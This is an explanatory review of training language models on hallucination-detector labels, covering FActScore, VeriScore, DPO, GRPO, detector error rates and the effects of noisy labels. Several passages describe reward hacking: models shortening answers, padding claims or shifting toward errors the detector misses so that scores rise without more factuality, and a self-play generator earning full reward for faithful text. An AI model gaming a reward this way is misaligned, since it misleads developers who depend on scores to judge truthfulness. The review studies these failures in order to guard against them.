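# Does fine-tuning on labels from automatic hallucination detectors improve factuality?

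## How a detector's verdicts become training labels

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes hallucinate. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination as content that is fluent and grammatical but factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. One way to reduce it is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples. This training needs labels that mark which of the model's statements are true. People label slowly, so developers often use a detector, an automatic system that judges whether a statement is true or supported (papers also call it a checker or a verifier). The model then learns from the detector's verdicts, including the wrong ones, so it may become more truthful or pick up the detector's mistakes.

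Factuality is agreement with the world, while faithfulness is agreement with a text the model was given, such as an article to summarise. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the agency rejected the vaccine is both unfaithful and false. If a summary instead adds that Merck made the vaccine, and the article never mentions Merck, the addition is true but still unfaithful. A faithful summary can also be false, if it repeats a wrong date from the article. Surveys as recent as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguish the two kinds of hallucination. The distinction matters for training because a model can learn only the standard that its detector applies.

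### The price of a human label

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, paid freelance fact-checkers to check short biographies written by three commercial models. Checking cost $4 per biography, and a batch of three took about 25 minutes. The biographies averaged only 110 to 155 words, but each contained 26 to 41 separate pieces of information to look up. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, put the same work at about 9 minutes for one biography and about $2,000 for 505. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, report similar figures for a wider range of questions, at about 10 minutes and $3.50 per response.

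A research group can afford to check a test set of a few hundred texts by hand, but training sets are larger. For their biography experiment, Tian and colleagues trained on ten biographies of each of 296 people. At the rates above, checking those 2,960 texts by hand would have cost about $12,000 and taken 440 hours, for one experiment on a small model. Some training methods also need verdicts on answers the model has just written, and the training run has to wait for them. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) found that even an automatic checker was too slow for this at two minutes per answer, so they rebuilt it to take under five seconds.

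### Splitting an answer and checking the pieces

A biography usually mixes true and false information, and often a single sentence does too. In ChatGPT's biographies, Min and colleagues counted 4.4 pieces of information per sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. They therefore score individual claims, which are single checkable statements (they call them "atomic facts"). For example, one model wrote that the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared in three named television shows. The annotators' list for that sentence has eight claims. Wikipedia supports four of them but does not support two, which are that she appeared in two of the shows. The annotators marked the remaining two, that those shows are TV shows, as irrelevant because they hardly matter if she was never in them.

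The automatic version of FActScore follows the same steps. A language model splits each sentence into claims. A search component fetches passages, five in the original set-up, from the person's Wikipedia page. A second language model receives the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?", in that order, and its reply is the verdict. The answer's score is its factual precision, the share of its claims that the detector judges true, and its detail level is the number of those claims. Min and colleagues define support relative to a chosen source, so a true claim that Wikipedia omits counts against the model.

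Biographies suit this procedure because they consist almost entirely of facts. Other answers also contain advice, opinions and examples, and a splitter that extracts everything produces claims such as "3.2 is a number". *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the details of time and place that identify it. It reads each sentence with its neighbours so it can replace pronouns such as "he" with names. It then uses each claim as a Google query, collects up to ten results, and has a language model label the claim supported or unsupported. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

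A claim labeled "unsupported" may still be true. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55% of them and contradicted 2.8%. The remaining 42% were inconclusive, mostly because the results didn't address some part of the claim. Because so few claims were contradicted, Song and colleagues merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category. A model trained on these labels mostly learns to avoid claims that a search failed to confirm, which overlap with false claims but are not the same set.

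### Detectors that look elsewhere

FActScore and VeriScore compare a claim with documents that they retrieve. In summarisation the task supplies the document, so the detector only has to test entailment, meaning whether the claim must be true if the document is. Researchers had built entailment checkers for summaries before FActScore, and Min and colleagues name them as an inspiration. These checkers measure faithfulness to the source, so they pass any error that the model copied from it.

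Other detectors need no document. Some sample a model's answers to the same question many times and measure how well they agree. Tian and colleagues turn the claim that Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello into the question "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", sample 20 answers, group the equivalent ones, and use the largest group's share of the answers as the claim's score. This method assumes that a model's answers vary more on subjects it has learned little about. However, a misconception that the model repeats every time receives the highest score. Other detectors use a probe, a small classifier that estimates a property such as likely falsehood from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text.

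The detector that takes the least compute asks a judge model whether a claim is true, without giving it any passages to check. Min and colleagues also tried this, following each claim with "True or False?", and it was less accurate at picking out unsupported claims than the same model with retrieval. Chen and colleagues reject a judge as the sole measure of factuality for long answers, because strong language models also hallucinate when they judge.

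All these detectors pass some false claims (false acceptances) and flag some true ones (false rejections). "False positive" is ambiguous because papers use it for both errors. Systematic errors, which recur on a recognisable kind of text, are more worrying for training than other errors because a model can learn the pattern.

### Four ways to train on a verdict

The simplest way to use a detector's verdicts is to filter training data. Developers run the detector over a training set, drop the examples it flags, and train on the rest. The model being trained can also write the examples itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, describes this as rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which the model answers each question, a check removes the wrong answers, and the model trains on what remains. For factual prose, the detector has to replace the answer key that this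 check uses in mathematics.

Developers can keep only the best of several answers, which is more selective than a filter that keeps everything above a threshold. Chen and colleagues sample ten answers to each prompt and score them all with VeriScore. They use the answer with the highest factual precision as the target for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a given text. They don't use the other nine, so the model learns nothing from them about what to avoid.

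Preference pairs restore some of that information. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one labelled better than the other based on the detector's scores. Tian and colleagues form every possible pair from the answers to a prompt and discard ties, so ten biographies of one person yield up to 45 pairs. Chen and colleagues keep at most one pair per prompt, the one with the widest gap in factual precision. They keep it only if the gap exceeds 0.1 and the answers differ in length by no more than about 10%.

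In the fourth use, online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training instead of learning from a fixed set of examples. The detector scores the answers, an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely, and the updated model then writes more. The detector is therefore scoring text written after its accuracy was measured.

### Two biographies, one pair

Tian and colleagues give "Write a short biography of Mary Wollstonecraft" as an example prompt. Suppose a model answers it twice. The first answer is "Mary Wollstonecraft was a writer, born in London in 1759. She wrote A Vindication of the Rights of Woman and died in 1798." The second is "Mary Wollstonecraft was a writer, born in Edinburgh in 1759. She wrote Frankenstein and married Percy Shelley." A FActScore-style detector splits each answer into five claims and checks them against her Wikipedia page.

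| Claims in the first answer | Verdict | Claims in the second answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was a writer | supported | She was a writer | supported |
| Her birthplace was London | supported | Her birthplace was Edinburgh | not supported |
| Her birth year was 1759 | supported | Her birth year was 1759 | supported |
| She wrote *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* | supported | She wrote *Frankenstein* | not supported |
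| She died in 1798 | not supported | She married Percy Shelley | not supported |
| **Factual precision** | **4/5 = 0.8** | **Factual precision** | **2/5 = 0.4** |

Mary Wollstonecraft died in 1797, and it was her daughter who wrote *Frankenstein* and married Shelley. The first answer is labeled preferred and the second dispreferred, and the pair goes into the training set. The pair records only which answer is preferred, so the ten verdicts are reduced to a single bit of information. The preferred answer gives the wrong year of death, and training will make that error more likely along with the rest of the answer. Chen and colleagues' rules would exclude this pair because the first answer has 35% more words than the second.

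### From scores to changes in the model

Training on a reward usually means maximising the following quantity, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

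Here $x$ is a prompt from the set $\mathcal{D}$ and $y$ is an answer. The model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives that answer probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the starting version, gives it probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is in this case the detector's score, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes its average over prompts and sampled answers. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

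Without the penalty, training would raise the score by any available means, including reward hacking, in which the score rises without the improvement it was meant to measure. For example, the one-sentence answer "Mary Wollstonecraft was a writer" has a factual precision of 1/1, which is higher than that of either biography above. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. But the penalty does not correct the reward itself. If the starting model already gives terse answers fairly often, it can shift towards them and incur only a small penalty.

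Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective from a fixed set of pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The derivation starts from a known result. For any reward $r$, the best model under the objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that for the reward gives

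$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor, which is impractical to compute but depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues then assume the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers share a prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Fitting the model to the recorded preferences means minimising

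$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad s(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is now the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the dispreferred one. $s(y)$ is the reward from the previous formula without its $Z(x)$ term, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training begins with $\pi_\theta$ equal to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so for the Wollstonecraft pair $s$ is zero for both answers and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)$, about 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the first biography relative to the second. The updates shrink as the model's ranking of the pair comes to match the label, and $\beta$ controls how far the probabilities must move before that happens.

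The detector affects this loss only by determining which answer is $y_w$. A pair scored 0.8 and 0.4 starts with the same weight as a pair scored 0.80 and 0.79, although a single wrong verdict could easily reverse the order of the second pair. This is why Chen and colleagues require a minimum gap between the two scores.

Online training usually relies on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, 64 in the original experiments, and the reward function scores them all. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely, in proportion to their distance from it, while a KL penalty again keeps the model near its reference. If four biographies score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the first becomes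 more likely, the last becomes less likely, and the middle two contribute nothing. Because each answer is judged only against the others in its group, GRPO tends to need many samples per prompt, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Subtracting the average also cancels a detector's error if it overrates every answer in the group by the same amount, but a detector that overrates a particular style still rewards answers in that style.

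### What would count as an improvement

A model trained on a detector's scores will probably score better on that detector, but this is weak evidence of factuality, because a model that had learned to make errors the detector misses would also score better. The grading has to come from people, or from a checker that works differently and was not used in training. People are not a perfect standard either. When Min and colleagues gave the same biographies to two fact-checkers, the fact-checkers agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on which model had written the text.

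Factual precision can also rise in undesirable ways, as with the one-sentence biography. To guard against this, Song and colleagues take the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number $K$ that counts as a complete answer, capped at 1. With $K=5$, the first Wollstonecraft biography scores 0.8 and the one-sentence version drops from 1.0 to 0.33. Rewarding the number of correct claims can have the opposite effect, encouraging a model to make many claims because some may be true, so *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) subtracts a fixed penalty for each claim. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), on a medical model, also treats a simple penalty on the share of false claims as open to reward hacking.

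Counting claims does not measure whether an answer is relevant. Chen and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that recites the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question, with excellent precision and plenty of detail. One check on this is the win rate, or how often a judge prefers the trained model's answer to the base model's. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) observes that claim checkers in general score what a model says, not what a rich answer should contain. Refusals can also go unscored, because FActScore averages only over the prompts that a model answers. In the original tests, ChatGPT answered 86% of prompts, while the older InstructGPT answered 99.5%.

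An experiment on detector labels therefore has to measure whether factuality rises when people or an independent checker do the grading, and how much the model loses in detail, relevance and willingness to answer.

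## Where automatic detectors go wrong

A detector has two error rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of hallucinated answers that it passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it flags. Many papers report recall and precision instead. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, so a recall of 80% means a false acceptance rate of 20%. Precision here is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, which is different from the factual precision of an answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision and F1 both depend on how common hallucinations are in the test set, so they don't carry over to other text. *Mycelium* (2026), a meta-study of detection research, makes the broader point that a score depends on both the detector and the benchmark.

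### Error rates on recent benchmarks

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of error. Three small models each answered 300 questions, and a person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, consulting outside sources where necessary. Seven language-model judges then labelled the same answers using only a short reference answer. The judges assessed faithfulness to the reference under one prompt and factual correctness under another, which included an instruction not to treat missing information as an error. The rates below pool the error counts over the three answering models.

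| Judge | Prompt | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | faithfulness | 1% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | correctness | 12% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | faithfulness | 11% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | correctness | 14% | 11% |
| Llama-3-8B | faithfulness | 27% | 43% |
| Llama-3-8B | correctness | 65% | 5% |

Changing the prompt made GPT-5.4 wrongly reject four fifths fewer correct answers, but also accept more hallucinated ones. The same change made the much smaller Llama-3-8B accept most hallucinations. Even with the better prompt, the two frontier judges accepted about one in eight hallucinated answers.

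Error rates also vary widely with the kind of text. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors on 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers, only 20 of which contained hallucinations. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of them and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the sound reviews. A Qwen3-32B model fine-tuned for the task caught all 20 but flagged 22% of the sound reviews, so 252 of its 272 flags were wrong. In finance, the detector in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) missed 1% of overt errors but 46% to 47% of two subtler kinds, errors in the size of figures and errors in implied claims. These rates come from a check of only 50 samples.

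### TRIVIA+ and the effect of long sources

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a benchmark of answers that models write from supplied passages, some as long as 94,000 characters. Its labels measure faithfulness to those passages. Detectors spot hallucinations that a model writes on request more easily than natural ones. A fine-tuned detector reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, an earlier benchmark of requested hallucinations, but no detector reached 0.7 on the three sets with natural errors. To collect natural errors efficiently, the researchers kept the questions on which a large commercial model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, then had two smaller models answer them.

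Eighteen trained annotators labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. In the first round, two people labelled each sample. If they disagreed, two more people labelled it, followed by another two if there was still no clear majority. For the remaining two thirds of the data, the researchers dropped the least reliable annotators and collected three labels per sample. An answer counted as unfaithful if any sentence in it was contradicted or not mentioned. The final dataset had 3,224 answers, 35% of them unfaithful. These "clean" labels still contain some errors, since a single annotator was right only about 77% of the time after training, and agreement among annotators was moderate.

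The detectors in the next table use older models than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The first three work by prompting Claude Sonnet 3.5. SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with other sampled answers. The false rejection rates are calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy reported in the paper.

| Detector | False acceptance | False rejection | F1, under 1,000 characters | F1, 1,000 to 5,000 | F1, over 5,000 |
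|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 18% | 29% | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Judge shown three examples | 15% | 32% | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Judge with optimised prompt | 17% | 34% | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 27% | 23% | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 17% | 47% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 23% | 30% | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Every detector has a lower F1 on passages above 5,000 characters. Part of this drop occurs because fewer answers to long passages are unfaithful (28%, compared with 40% for short ones). That difference alone would lower F1 by about 0.09 for a detector with the prompted judge's overall error rates, which is as much as the judge's F1 actually fell. F1 fell more than twice as much for the fine-tuned model and SelfCheckGPT with Claude, so long passages probably make them less accurate.

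### Errors in claims, evidence and verdicts

Claim extraction is the first step that can fail. A language model that splits an answer into claims may correct a mistake as it rewrites the sentence. If an answer gives 1798 as the year Mary Wollstonecraft died and the extractor writes "She died in 1797", the detector passes a claim that isn't in the answer. To prevent this, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, instruct their extractor to copy claims word for word.

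Combining the verdicts on individual claims can also add errors. Oukelmoun and colleagues flag an entire answer if the evidence against any one claim is at least as strong as the evidence for it. Under such a rule, a detector that wrongly flags 2% of true claims, with independent errors, will flag a fully correct answer of 20 claims with probability $1-0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. Averaging the verdicts, as FActScore does, would lower that answer's score by only 0.05 for each wrong verdict.

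Missing evidence is the main source of false rejections in the tests by Valjakka and colleagues. In an example from TRIVIA+, a passage says the Battle of Gettysburg had the most casualties of the war but gives no number. The answer adds that there were over 50,000 casualties, so the annotators label it unfaithful. That label is correct for faithfulness, but if the figure is true, it is a false rejection for factuality. When Valjakka and colleagues removed such additions from answers, the false rejection rate under the faithfulness prompt fell from 53% to 23%.

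A source passage can also appear to support a claim when it does not. The TRIVIA+ guidelines describe an answer that gives a bank's share price for 8 August 2024 but takes it from a passage dated 1 August. The number matches, so a detector that does not check the date would pass the claim.

A detector can give the wrong verdict even when it has the right claim and the right evidence. Zhang (2026), in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, fine-tuned a small model to check quantities in summaries of scientific text. It recognised 96.7% of correct restatements. When Zhang rewrote quantities in equivalent units, such as 95 °C as 368.15 K or 0.5 mol/L as 500 mmol/L, accuracy fell to 36.5%. The model handled synonyms and spelled-out unit names, so the unit conversion itself was the problem. Adding converted examples to the training data raised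 accuracy on these rewrites to 98.2%. The test covers only Zhang's own model, and other checkers may handle units better, but it shows that a detector with good average accuracy can be wrong most of the time on one recognisable kind of text. A model trained on such a detector's verdicts could learn to avoid unit conversions.

Detectors that rely on a model's uncertainty can make a different verdict error, mistaking uncertainty about wording for uncertainty about the answer. Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, point out that a model choosing between "big" and "small" can have the same word probabilities as one choosing between "big" and "huge". Only the first case suggests uncertainty about the answer, but a detector that receives only the probabilities can't distinguish the two. Their best probability-only detector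 ranked a random correct answer above a random hallucinated one 72% of the time, averaged over three models and three datasets. Adding the identities of the candidate words raised this to 79%.

### Truth or surface features

A detector could also score well by relying on features that merely accompany true statements. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, trained a simple classifier to predict human verdicts on summaries from surface features such as word overlap with the source. All six automatic metrics they tested did much worse on the summaries that this classifier misclassified with high confidence.

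They then compared edits that corrected a factual error in a summary with edits that changed only the wording. Rewording changed some metrics' scores more than correcting the error did. Most metrics also rose when the researchers appended a random sentence from the source to a summary that was still wrong, and some rose when they appended phrases with no content. GPT-4o-mini, prompted to act as a judge, was robust to these tricks but sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When the source was accurate, it scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases. This rose to 3.1% when the source contradicted well-known facts and the unsupported summary was true.

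Later tests mostly confirm these problems. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) applied meaning-preserving edits to summaries of long documents and found that the scores from all six metrics it tested changed to some degree. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scores fall as errors accumulate by adding errors to correct answers in four steps. In one example, the date of the US Declaration of Independence changes from 4 July 1776 to 5 August 1776, then to 1781, and by the last step British rule has become Spanish rule. Metrics that split answers into claims tracked the errors better than judges that scored the whole answer.

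Ramprasad and Wallace found a prompted judge to be the most reliable detector, but the two results are compatible. A judge can ignore harmless rewording and still fail to distinguish an answer with two errors from one with four. This distinction matters for labelling preference pairs, where both answers often contain errors.

### When one judge labels the data and grades the result

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues also relabelled the answers in the TRIVIA+ test set with a prompted language model, which matched the human labels 74.9% of the time. The judge shown three examples was 93.0% accurate against these machine labels but 73.8% accurate against the human labels. The judge and the labelling model use almost the same prompt and give different labels to only 7% of answers. These figures imply that they make the same error on about 22% of answers, and scoring against the machine labels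 counts all of those errors as correct.

The judge with the optimised prompt gained almost as much, rising from 71.8% to 91.3%. SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned detector, which work differently, gained no accuracy from the machine labels. Their F1 scores rose, but the machine labels mark about 47% of answers as hallucinated instead of 35%, which by itself tends to raise F1. The large inflation therefore appears only where the grader and the detector share most of their design.

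For comparison, the researchers also corrupted 15% of the human labels in three ways. The judge shown three examples was 71.6% accurate when they swapped in the labels of annotators who had disagreed with the final verdict, 68.4% when they swapped in dissenting labels from all annotators, and 65.6% when they flipped labels at random. Random flips make a detector look worse than it is because many of them fall on easy answers that it judged correctly. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that dissenting labels fall mostly on hard answers, where a detector's errors in both directions partly cancel.

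The same problem arises when one detector both labels a model's training data and grades the trained model. Let $h$ be the share of the model's claims that are false, $a$ the detector's false acceptance rate and $r$ its false rejection rate. The share of claims that the detector passes is

$$S=(1-h)(1-r)+ha.$$

Suppose 30% of a model's claims are false ($h=0.3$), and the detector wrongly flags 15% of the true claims ($r=0.15$) and misses 20% of the false ones ($a=0.2$). The detector then accepts 65.5% of all claims ($S=0.655$). If training leaves $h$ at 0.3 but shifts the false claims towards kinds that the detector misses, raising $a$ to 0.6, $S$ rises to 0.775. The model appears to have improved by 12 percentage points but is no more factual. $S$ also rises if the model stops making true claims of a kind that the detector wrongly flags, because $r$ then falls.

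Using a judge from another company to grade the results may not be enough. Valjakka and colleagues tested seven judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and open-weight developers, and all seven made more false rejections than false acceptances under the faithfulness prompt. A different judge using the same criterion would repeat much of the error. Checking the results against a sample that people have labelled using the intended criterion is safer, and Valjakka and colleagues recommend this for any automatic labeller.

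### Detectors trained on machine-made labels

Many detectors are trained on another system's labels. In TRIVIA+, training the Mistral-7B detector on the language model's labels instead of human ones lowered its F1 from 0.663 to 0.643, and training it on human labels corrupted in three different ways lowered it to between 0.631 and 0.638. The prompted judges use only a few labelled examples, so their F1 fell by at most 0.014. The fine-tuned detector's losses are small for a test set of 645 answers, so they are weak evidence of harm. The experiments showed no significant difference between systematic and random noise, although the paper's introduction says that systematic noise does more damage. Zhang reported a clearer failure, in which the fine-tuned model got worse as more labels from a rule-based checker were used.

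In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) generate both the examples and the labels automatically. They train one copy of a small model as a detector, initially on human labels, and another copy as a generator that writes hallucinated answers to questions about a document. The detector judges each answer ten times. The generator gets more reward the less often the detector flags its answer, but none if the detector never flags it. The detector then trains on these new answers, all labelled "hallucinated", mixed with answers from the base model that were meant to be faithful. The cycle can then repeat.

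One round of training raised the F1 of a Qwen2.5-7B detector from 78.9 to 80.5 on RAGTruth, a human-labelled benchmark. Repeated rounds help only if the generator keeps changing. In a separate test with a 4-billion-parameter model, two rounds raised the average score on another benchmark from 82.5 to 84.4, but lowered it to 73.6 when the generator was frozen. GPT-5.2 scored 86.1 on the same benchmark.

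The main weakness is the labels, because the generator can be rewarded for writing a faithful answer. The detector correctly passes the answer, but the system records it as a hallucination that escaped detection. Yang and colleagues therefore give the reward only if the answer omits the known correct answer or introduces a name found in neither the question nor the document, and they penalise refusals and empty replies. When they removed the first of these safeguards, the generator's average reward reached 1.0, and none of the ten answers they checked by hand contained a hallucination. With all safeguards in place, nine out of ten did, so some of the labels used to train the detector are probably still wrong.

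## What wrong labels do to training: theory and controlled experiments

A detector's two error rates are enough to work out what random mistakes do to training. Suppose a detector accepts true claims at rate $t$ and false claims at rate $f$, so its false rejection rate is $1-t$ and its false acceptance rate is $f$. If a share $p$ of an answer's claims is true, the answer's expected score is

$$pt+(1-p)f=f+(t-f)\,p.$$

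The first term, $f$, is the same for every answer, so it cancels when training compares two answers. The difference between their scores is then the difference in their true shares multiplied by $J=t-f$, known as Youden's index. $J$ is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that accepts true and false claims equally often. If a detector accepts false claims more often than true ones, $J$ is negative, so answers with a larger share of false claims score higher and training makes the model less factual.

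A detector with $t=0.9$ and $f=0.3$ has $J=0.6$. It gives an answer with 16 true claims out of 20 an expected score of $0.3+0.6\times0.8=0.78$, and an answer with 12 true claims out of 20 an expected score of $0.3+0.6\times0.6=0.66$. The true gap of 0.20 shrinks to 0.12, but the better answer still scores higher on average.

Chance can reverse the order in a single comparison. If the detector's errors are independent, the first score has a variance of $(16\times0.9\times0.1+4\times0.3\times0.7)/20^2=0.0057$, and the same calculation gives 0.0069 for the second. The difference between the scores has a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.0126}$, or about 0.112. By a normal approximation, the worse answer scores higher in about 14% of such pairs. About one in seven of DPO's training labels would then be wrong, but the average update would still favour the better answers.

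Wrong labels are less common when answers are longer. With 100 claims per answer and the same shares of true claims, the worse answer is preferred less than 1% of the time. Errors become more frequent when the two answers are similarly accurate. If they have 16 and 15 true claims out of 20, about 39% of the labels are wrong, which supports Chen and colleagues' decision to drop pairs with similar scores.

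### One kind of error that always passes

If the detector accepts one kind of false claim, such as invented awards, at a rate of 0.9, an answer with 12 true claims and 8 invented awards has an expected score of 0.90. This is higher than the score of the answer with 16 true claims and 4 ordinary errors, which is still 0.78. Longer answers make this wrong order more certain.

Measuring the error rate only before training can miss this. If invented awards make up 5% of the model's false claims and the detector accepts 27% of the other false claims, $f$ is still about 0.3 and $J$ about 0.6. Training then makes invented awards more common, so $f$ rises towards 0.9 and $J$ falls towards zero.

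*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and as systematic if it also depends on something in the question or the answer, such as a keyword. The detector's error rates change during training as the model learns to trigger or avoid a systematic error.

### When random errors only slow learning

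Researchers have tested these predictions mainly on arithmetic, mathematics and code, where a program can check the final answer or run the code. They train a model by online reinforcement learning on deliberately corrupted verdicts from the checker, then grade the model with the uncorrupted checker.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO under random errors. Let $w$ be the probability that the model answers a given prompt wrongly. Because GRPO standardises the scores within each group, correct answers end up ahead of wrong ones by $J/\sigma$ on average, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the simplest case, with one way to be right and one way to be wrong, $w$ changes over training time $\tau$ as

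$$\frac{dw}{d\tau}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[w(1-w)\big]^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If $J$ is positive, errors die out, and a smaller $J$ only makes this take longer. By their estimate, a checker with $J=0.5$ needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. They summarise this as noise changing the rate of learning but not its fate.

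The result holds only if the errors are random and $J$ stays positive. The model must already answer correctly some of the time, since otherwise training has no correct answers to reinforce. The updates must be small and use fresh samples, with no KL penalty, and training must run long enough.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the unit tests' pass/fail results at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps with the KL penalty switched off. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

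| $J$ | False acceptance | False rejection | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes at $J=0$, as the theory predicts. The runs do not show that the noisy models would eventually catch up, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

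False acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same $J$. One reason, according to the formula, is that about 87% of the answers were wrong at the start. A checker that accepts 70% of those wrong answers gives widely scattered scores, with $\sigma$ of about 0.44. A checker that rejects 70% of correct answers has a $\sigma$ of about 0.19, so its $J/\sigma$ is more than twice as large. This advantage reverses once more than half of the answers are correct, so the comparison does not prove that random false acceptances are always worse. The type of error also matters for real judges. In tests by Valjakka and colleagues, Llama-3-8B had a $J$ of 0.30 under both prompts, but made more false rejections under one and more false acceptances under the other.

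### When random errors also lower the final result

Training for factuality usually includes a KL penalty, and with this penalty, random errors change the outcome of training as well as its speed. The derivation of DPO contains the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward. Replacing $r$ with the expected score $f+Jp$ and dropping the constant leaves $\exp(Jp/\beta)$. Random errors therefore have the same effect as using a perfect detector and raising the penalty weight from $\beta$ to $\beta/J$.

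With $\beta=0.1$ and a true gap of 0.20, training with a perfect detector multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. With $J=0.6$ the factor is $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3, and longer training doesn't change it. Developers could compensate by lowering $\beta$ if they knew $J$. Rad and colleagues find a similar effect in GRPO, where the penalty makes the model's error rate settle between its starting value and zero.

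*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors published up to September 2026. The results for random noise vary widely. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4.

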